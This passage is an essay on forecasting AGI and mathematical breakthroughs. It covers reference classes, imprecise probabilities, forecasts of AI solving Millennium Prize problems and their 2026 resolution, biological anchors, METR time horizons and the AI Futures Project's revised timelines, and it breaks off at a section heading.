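Davidson chose *k* by looking at reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for having picked successes. This gave a *k* of 50 on an optimistic reading and 300 on a cautious one. Another class, inventions that transformed work and society, suggested a *k* above 130 if history contains two of them. As a check, he considered the perhaps ten transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. A *k* below 100 for each would have implied more breakthroughs per decade than he thought credible.

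Mathematical conjectures, which are precise statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved, offered better data. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people proposed and settled them. The share still open fell along a curve with a half-life of about 117 years. The yearly chance of a solution was therefore about 1/170, and the chance over 14 years would be

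1 − 2^(−14/117) ≈ 8%.

Davidson's formula gives only 5.5% when *k* is 170 and there have been 70 failures. The fixed half-life gives a higher figure because it implies that a conjecture open for 70 years is no harder than a new one, while Davidson takes 70 years of failure as a sign of difficulty.

The list has biases in both directions. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes solutions look faster than they were. She also notes that especially hard problems may be more famous, which makes solutions look slower. Davidson considered this the least informative of the reference classes because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

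Nobody could have predicted what any of these proofs would contain, but as a group they arrived at a fairly steady rate. This matters to the dispute with Popperians because it means people can know something about when discoveries will come without knowing what they will be, at least across many problems. Popper's warning that a trend may not continue applies here too.

On August 1, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians described developments like these as a phase transition in what AI can do in mathematics. Now that AI is solving such problems, a half-life taken from centuries of human work is a poor guide to how long a conjecture will stay open.

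### Ranges and deep uncertainty

If the evidence does not single out one number, a person can hold a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Suppose someone's range for AGI by 2036 is Davidson's 1% to 18%. They would pay up to 1p for a ticket that pays £1 if AGI arrives by then, and would sell such a ticket for 18p or more. Between those prices they would do neither. A bookmaker cannot guarantee them a loss with bets they decline, so the Dutch book argument does not show that they need a single figure.

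The drawback of a range is that it can leave a decision unsettled. If a choice is worth making only when the chance is above 10%, a range of 1% to 18% is not enough to decide. The person then needs another rule, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case, and people disagree about which rule is best.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay from 2026, uses Bayesian reasoning to defend giving ranges of probability. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on a theory after new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the theory predicted the evidence than its rival did. If two theories about whether AI will destroy humanity predict everything seen so far equally well, the ratio is 1, and people who began with very different odds will still disagree as much as before, however much of this data they collect.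 A commenter objected that aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still work out that a moon-sized meteor would be fatal. The author agreed, because the aliens would know the physics, but replied that the mechanism is in dispute for AI.

The problem is milder for AGI dates, since some evidence does favour one side. Suppose the coding agents of late 2025 were twice as likely to appear if known methods suffice for AGI as if they don't. A forecaster who had given known methods a 20% chance of sufficing should then have moved to 33%, and one who had said 80% should have moved to 89%. They would still be 56 points apart, down from 60, and would need much more evidence of this strength to come close to agreeing.

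Deep uncertainty is a more radical difficulty. It arises when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or how to model them. Walker describes a distinction between small and large worlds that the economist Ken Binmore took from Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory. In a small world, people can plan for every possible outcome before they act, while in a large one they have to deal with some outcomes as they arise. Savage thought his theory made sense only in small worlds. Whether AGI arrives by 2040 can be a small-world question if it is defined well. But most decisions about AGI also depend on what governments, employers and AI companies would do next, which is a large-world question.

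Even a wide range for *G* may not change the overall chance much. The earlier forecaster gives known methods a 50% chance of sufficing and, if they do, a 60% chance of producing AGI by 2030. If we treat each year as a trial in the case where an idea is missing, *G* is 5.3% when *k* is 2 and 0.4% when *k* is 1,000. The overall chance is then between 30% and 33%, instead of the 30% to 80% possible when *G* could be anything. This narrow range depends on treating the coming years like those since 1956. If AI greatly speeds up the search for the missing idea, *G* could be much higher.

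### Numbers as grounds for public policy

A probability estimate may be good enough for a private bet but too weak to justify a law. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to using estimates of human extinction from AI to justify burdensome public measures, such as restricting the release of AI models. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, so the forecaster must be able to supply one.

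Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use a reference class of similar past cases, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physical theory, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate geopolitical forecasts, was 0.38%.

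A good track record would not show which forecaster was right about unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. It would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would get the better Brier score. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate tiny risks without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

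This part of the argument does not apply to most AGI timelines, because chances such as 8% or 40% are not tiny. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% illustrates that the complaint about reference classes still applies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy if the milestone is meaningful. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought policymakers could learn little from it, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

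Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy too. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and a reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle and does not follow from the weakness of the forecasts.

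They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A risk researcher whose emails Marcus has quoted similarly suggests first working out how high a probability would have to be to change a particular decision. A retraining scheme that is worth its cost at a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 is also worth it at 15%, so a government could adopt it without deciding whether to count trials in years or in computing power. If the scheme is worth its cost only above 10%, the government has to decide how to count them.

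## Forecasts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem

In 2024 and 2025, several groups of people gave dates or probabilities for AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, and in 2026 AI solved one. The problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000. Until then, mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, and they did it without AI. Many of the forecasters thought the other six needed new ideas, so the outcome is the closest thing yet to a test of whether people can forecast the arrival of new knowledge.

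### What forecasters expected

In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public told LEAP how likely they thought AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups gave similar figures. If one person gave all three of those answers, and the chance rose evenly during the 2030s, it would reach 50% in about 2038.

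Individual experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave 95% or more, and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less.

AI researchers expected a longer wait. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a similar question, and their median date was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This was the fourth round of a survey that Katja Grace has led since 2016 (AI Impacts' *FAQ*). The third round, in 2023, produced the HLMI date of 2047. Its respondents put a Millennium-type problem 27 years away (VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*), or about 2050, which is about four years earlier than the date from the fourth round.

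Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) set a stricter target. The AI had to work independently, and its proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people submitted forecasts, and their median forecast was December 2035.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the LEAP panel, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

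### Why the experts disagreed

Many of the LEAP panellists with high forecasts justified them by citing a remark Demis Hassabis made in January 2025. He said that Google DeepMind, working with a group of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within "a year or year and a half". The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids such as water. Panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on any of the problems.

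The two camps also interpreted the same test results differently. AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and optimists expected the improvement to continue. A mathematician on the panel objected that Olympiad contestants are gifted teenagers who spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve. AI still solved fewer than 10% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

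Much of the disagreement was about whether a conceptual breakthrough was necessary. Panellists with low forecasts wrote that the problems required "truly out of the box thinking" and that AI would need entirely new architectures to do it. One doubted that reinforcement learning could make a model better than the best humans, since somebody has to create the practice problems and the rewards. Panellists with high forecasts thought that ordinary improvements to language models would be enough, especially if they worked with mathematicians and proof-checking software. They also pointed out that mathematics is unusually easy to check.

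### How one superforecaster reached 40%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who works on LEAP, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave a probability of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2030 figure was about twice the median for both experts and superforecasters.

Under the wording, AI would count as having substantially assisted if five specialists agreed that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Mayland allowed for a panel that might interpret this generously. He assumed that the Clay Institute would decide whether a problem had been solved. Its rules require that a solution be published in an outlet it accepts, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept the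 result. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to be published before the end of 2025 and approved almost as soon as the two years were up. Mayland gave 2% because he thought the chance of this was negligible.

Mayland's interviewer suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, which would imply about an 18% chance of at least one in five years and 46% in fifteen. Mayland replied that the problems are much older than the prize. He roughly estimated that they had been around for 100 years on average, and one had been solved, which is one solution in about 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving at least one of the six open problems would be only about 4% in five years and 12% in fifteen. His own forecasts of 40% and 80% must therefore have come almost entirely from his beliefs about AI.

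When the interviewer asked whether AI's scores on mathematics tests were a useful guide, Mayland said he didn't know. But he reminded himself of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. A problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century might not be as hard for AI.

Hassabis's remark influenced Mayland's forecast most. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating, and described this part of a forecaster's job as being "a bullshit filter". He was surprised that the rest of the panel had not given the remark more weight. He also thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040, which raised his later figure.

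Finally, Mayland imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He might have believed too much of the hype about AI or overestimated how hard the problems were for a machine. He thought the second mistake was more likely, because mathematicians were already using AI and it was not going to get worse.

A follower of Deutsch would find little here that counts as an explanation. Mayland did not claim to know how anyone would solve a Millennium problem, and his figure for 2030 depended heavily on how much he trusted one executive. But he had good reasons for trusting that executive somewhat, and he stated them clearly enough that others could dispute each one.

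### The solutions of 2026

By spring 2026 Hassabis's remark looked less likely to prove right. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* reported that mathematicians working with Google DeepMind were looking for a "blowup", a flow whose speed becomes infinite. They were starting with the Euler equations, which leave out friction, and assumed in their simulations that the fluid spins around a central axis. In February three mathematicians proved that almost any Euler blowup with this symmetry would disappear once friction was added back. One of them, Vlad Vicol, said of the approach, "It doesn't look promising." Other prominent mathematicians thought a solution was close.

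The solution came from another company, OpenAI. On September 1 it heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and it set a new internal model to work on all six that remained. The model had been in training only since late August. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 and cost millions of dollars in computing. After 88 hours the agents had a proof that a smooth fluid, pushed by a smooth force, can blow up in finite time. Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI.

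Another team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been close. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, with much help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had begun only after hearing about their work. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

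On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)).

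### Solved, but not officially

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not recognised either solution, and its rules prevent it from doing so soon. Its *Millennium Prize Rules* (2022) allow an award "if and only if" a solution meets all the conditions, including a two-year wait after publication. Even if OpenAI's release in September 2026 counted as publication, the wait would last until September 2028. If only journal publication counts, any recognition will come later. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

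The Riemann proof may take longer to evaluate than the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, the institute predicted an arduous journey from the computer-checked proof to "rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when computer proofs were much less developed, but said that their principles remain valid and that an unhurried evaluation is still valuable.

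The delay between a solution and its recognition reverses the ranking of some forecasts. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for three forecasts about the end of 2027, assuming the institute keeps its two-year rule.

| Forecaster | Probability by end of 2027 | Score if a solution is enough | Score if the institute must recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Todd | 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
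| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Mayland has the worst score on one reading and the best on the other. He was deliberately forecasting recognition, so it would be unfair to count his 2% as a mistake. Todd calls his 7% "woefully off". He had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

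The same ambiguity affects the panel's figure for 2030. Recognition by then is possible if a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof by 2028 and mathematicians accept it promptly. If recognition takes as long as it did for Poincaré, it will come in the 2030s, and an expert who gave 20% because of the prize rules will have been sensible. Without the written reasons, nobody could distinguish that expert from one who gave 20% because AI seemed incapable of new ideas.

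### What each side can claim

Critics of dated forecasts can fairly say that most people who forecast a date for this discovery were wrong by many years. The solution came about 28 years before the surveyed researchers' median date and nine years before the Metaculus median, although the Metaculus forecast also allowed time for a journal to publish the proof. People close to the work did no better. Fifteen months before the solution, the Clay Institute's president had said AI was very far from solving such problems, and OpenAI's staff did not expect a solution in the week they got one.

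Nearly all the wrong forecasts, however, underestimated AI, whereas people who complain of hype would have expected overestimates. The panellists who relied on the need for deep new concepts repeated Michelson's mistake of assuming that new ideas would not arrive. So did Marcus, if he meant that what he called "pure fantasy" would not happen.

Forecasters can reply that a 10% forecast did not rule out a solution, and point to the quarter of LEAP's experts who gave at least a 50% chance of one by 2030. If a solution is enough, the outcome favours a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by five to one.

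The reasons given for the high forecasts also proved roughly right. Panellists had said that improved language models, combined with proof-checking software and the work of mathematicians, would be enough. This should appeal to critics such as Chugg, who would rather judge a forecaster's arguments than the numbers, but it is also awkward for them because the better arguments came with higher numbers.

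Hassabis came closest on the date. His forecast of a year and a half from January 2025 pointed to July 2026, and OpenAI's agents finished on September 5. But he was talking about his own company's project with a group of mathematicians. A rival solved the problem instead, using agents based on a language model, which have little in common with the AI in the simulations that Vicol criticised. Like Amalrik's forecast about the Soviet Union, his was nearly right about the timing but wrong about how it would happen. His remark was still informative because it identified a problem that was close to being solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says that breakthroughs in the surrounding field had been raising hopes of a solution for several years.

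How much this bears on Popper's argument depends on how new the key idea was. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. If most of the necessary knowledge already existed, the optimists were predicting hard work on a known approach, which Popper's argument allows. The Riemann hypothesis might be a better test, but people do not yet understand the proof well enough to say how original it is. In 2025, experts disagreed about whether AI needed a breakthrough to solve a Millennium problem, and they disagree about whether AGI needs one.

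### From mathematics to AGI

The questions in LEAP and the survey of researchers date from before anyone knew the answers, so nobody picked them in hindsight to make forecasters look slow. But they amount to little more than one case. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came within three months of each other because AI had become much better at mathematics, so a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have got both wrong.

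Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because ten thousand agents can try ideas and check them by computer without waiting for a customer, a patient or a regulator. So if forecasters were too pessimistic about mathematics, they may not be too pessimistic about messier work such as running a shop.

Mayland was more optimistic than the LEAP experts about mathematics but much more cautious about driverless taxis. He expected them to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the experts' median forecast was 7.3%. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with each city and each set of regulations in turn. Slow deployment matters more for definitions of AGI that require a product on sale at a tolerable price than for those that require only the ability.

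The structure of the question also mattered. LEAP's forecasters only had to predict when the first of six problems would be solved, and OpenAI's agents tried all six and solved one. If AGI needs several abilities that present systems lack, it will arrive only when researchers have supplied the last of them. Suppose six abilities are missing, and each independently has a 10% chance of being developed by 2030. The chance that at least one is developed is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, while the chance that all six are is one in a million. In reality the chances would not be independent, since one advance might supply several abilities at once, but early success with the easiest would still be little help in predicting when the hardest will be developed.

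## Dates drawn from trends

Nobody knows how many abilities AI still lacks or how hard each will be to develop. Many forecasters therefore set that question aside and extrapolate something they can measure. If a quantity stands at *x* today, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *X*, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂(*X*/*x*),

where log₂(*X*/*x*) is the number of doublings between the two levels. Measurements give a forecaster *x*, and past measurements suggest a value for *d*. The target *X* is harder to justify, because nobody has seen a system that has reached it.

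### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used biology to estimate how many arithmetical operations it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and then estimated when a company could afford that many.

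Computer science had no answer to the first question, so Cotra used several comparisons with living things, known as biological anchors. If a brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years, which would be enough for a machine that learned as efficiently as a person. At the other extreme, a machine might need as many operations as the nervous systems of all animals have performed during evolution, around 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these two, which were based on training a neural network about as large as a brain, and thought there was roughly an even chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough.

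To turn this into a date, Cotra projected the price of computing, the progress of algorithms and the amount companies would spend. Rounded figures show how the three combine. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost roughly $5 million, so reaching 10³⁵ operations would take about 38 doublings. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, that provides 12 of the doublings by 2050. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every three years, they provide another 10. The other 16 have to come from higher spending, which would reach about $330 billion for a single training run.

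Cotra's median was about 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040. The predicted date depends heavily on the target. Lowering the target from 10³⁵ operations to 10³² in the example above removes ten doublings, or about eight years at the example's average pace.

In the best-known objection, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued that engineers can learn almost nothing from a brain's computing power about a machine that works differently. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computing AGI needs depends on the algorithm, and nobody had the right one.

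Carl Shulman, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Anyone forecasting from inputs should therefore focus most on the one that has changed most. Others in the discussion doubted that more computing power could make up for old ideas. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of computing power would let a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3.

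Some evidence from chess supports both of them. Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern program, which could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the budget by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks like the main cause of progress. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, software looks much more important, because the old program can hardly reach that level however much computing power it gets. AGI is more like the second case, since it lies beyond what any program could do when Cotra was writing.

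Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens the estimate of how much computation AGI requires more than it weakens the trends. Cotra's anchors range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ floating-point operations, a gap of 56 doublings. Such a wide range honestly reflects how little was known, but it also makes the median depend mostly on the weights Cotra chose for the anchors, and no measurement in 2020 could determine those weights.

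### Time horizons

METR measures what AI systems can do instead of comparing them with the brain. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

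The best model in that first study had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that it comes from the same curve and is always much shorter, but is more useful to someone deciding which tasks to give a model without checking its work. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that should take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still a small number on which to base claims about the longest tasks.

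Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, and a forecaster decides that AI will be able to replace programmers once the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one work-year. The horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about 7 doublings. That would take 28 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, giving a date of April 2029, or 49 months if it doubles every 7 months, giving a date of January 2031.

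METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The post also describes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. It warns that the faster rate may partly reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, which AI companies have focused on.

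The target is again a matter of judgement. People do year-long projects in pieces, so perhaps a system with a one-month horizon could too. Or perhaps no horizon measured by METR's tests is long enough, because the tasks have clearer goals than real projects. Lowering the target from three work-years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which moves the date about six months earlier at the faster rate and eleven months at the slower one.

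The choice of tasks matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The post's author had expected a factor of 4. On tasks randomly chosen from AI companies' work, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than METR's. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of progress at the faster rate, so two forecasters who agree on the rate and the target can still give dates more than a year apart if they have different tasks in mind.

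These limits get less attention than the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. But the graph is getting harder to extend. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' abilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved. One likely reason is that timing a person on a 1,000-hour task takes half a year of that person's work.

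### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, relied partly on time horizons to forecast a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the later Automated Coder but somewhat harder to reach. In one version of its model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The reasoning was that a system that can do a one-month project needs few new skills to do a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take several.

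In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Its main target was this accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

10*d*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

months. However large *n* is, this never exceeds 10*d*. With a first doubling of 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whatever level the forecaster thinks AI must reach.

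The starting point also has little effect on the date. Seven doublings take 21 months on this curve. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, AI would need 17 doublings, which would take 33 months, only a year longer. The date therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve. Titotal argued that there was little evidence for that shape, that other curves fitted METR's few data points about as well, and that the model, when run backwards, did not match past time horizons. Titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on such a model.

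Replying for the group, Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that if AI can ever do tasks of any length as well as people can, its horizon has to become infinite at some date, and a steady exponential never does. This is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point, but not to expect acceleration of 10% per doubling, starting now. Lifland also said that the group's forecasts had never rested on the model alone. He and colleagues later gave the example that the model had put the superhuman coder at December 2028, but Lifland had distrusted it and named 2030.

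The group has since conceded much of the point about the curve. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will accelerate, and that this "can lead to vastly different predictions". They also said it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder.

### Three revisions in nine months

In December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model and made the Automated Coder its main milestone. The dates moved later, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before it could do all the coding. Every revision after that moved the dates earlier.

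| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone than the others, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to replace a company's researchers, not only its programmers. The change in November was therefore larger than it looks from the dates alone.

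The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, explains that month's change. METR's new task set showed a faster trend than the old one, and three new models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

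The record 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, 12 doublings short of three work-years, or 6,000 hours. Those doublings would take 66 months at the old rate and 48 at Kokotajlo's new one. Cutting the target to one work-year shortens the wait to about 42 months. The new doubling time, for which METR had data, accounts for three-quarters of the total reduction, and the lower target, which was based on an impression of one model, accounts for the rest. The group's model also allows for AI to speed up research, so its dates are earlier than these.

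In August the group added two methods that do not need a target horizon. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20 as the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

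The present uplift is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 but probably understated it, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. They also cite a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average was 4. Using 1.2 in the same calculation gives a date of May 2029, while using 4 gives September 2027. Uncertainty about the present uplift therefore shifts the date by about 20 months, even if the doubling time lasts and 20 is the right target.

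Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident as a result. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three. The authors tried not to look at the results first, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They were more cautious in their ranges than in their medians. Lifland put the middle 80% of the probability for an Automated Coder between June 2027 and October 2070.

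### METR's estimate of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate that led the group to change its dates again within a week. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

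The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. After October 2025 it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

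Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on the judgement of people who saw the evidence and were quite uncertain about it.

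The claim that AI is improving "twice as fast" has a further difficulty. Gregory Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If scores only rank models, a faster rise in scores doesn't establish that ability is growing faster. Ten points near the top of an index may represent a small gain or an enormous one. This objection applies less to time horizons because hours have a meaning outside the test, although nobody has shown that a model with a two-hour horizon is twice as able as one with a one-hour horizon.

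Cotra, who now works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought it the most important news about AI risk in years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a doubling of overall progress implies a much greater speed-up of the researchers. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI has not accelerated, so new algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

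√(labour × computing power),

and with computing power unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

Cotra notes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But each step depends on an assumption. If labour mattered less than computing power, the same progress would require an even larger increase in labour, which would be harder to believe. The staff's own figure is also weak confirmation, because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

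### How the November forecast was made

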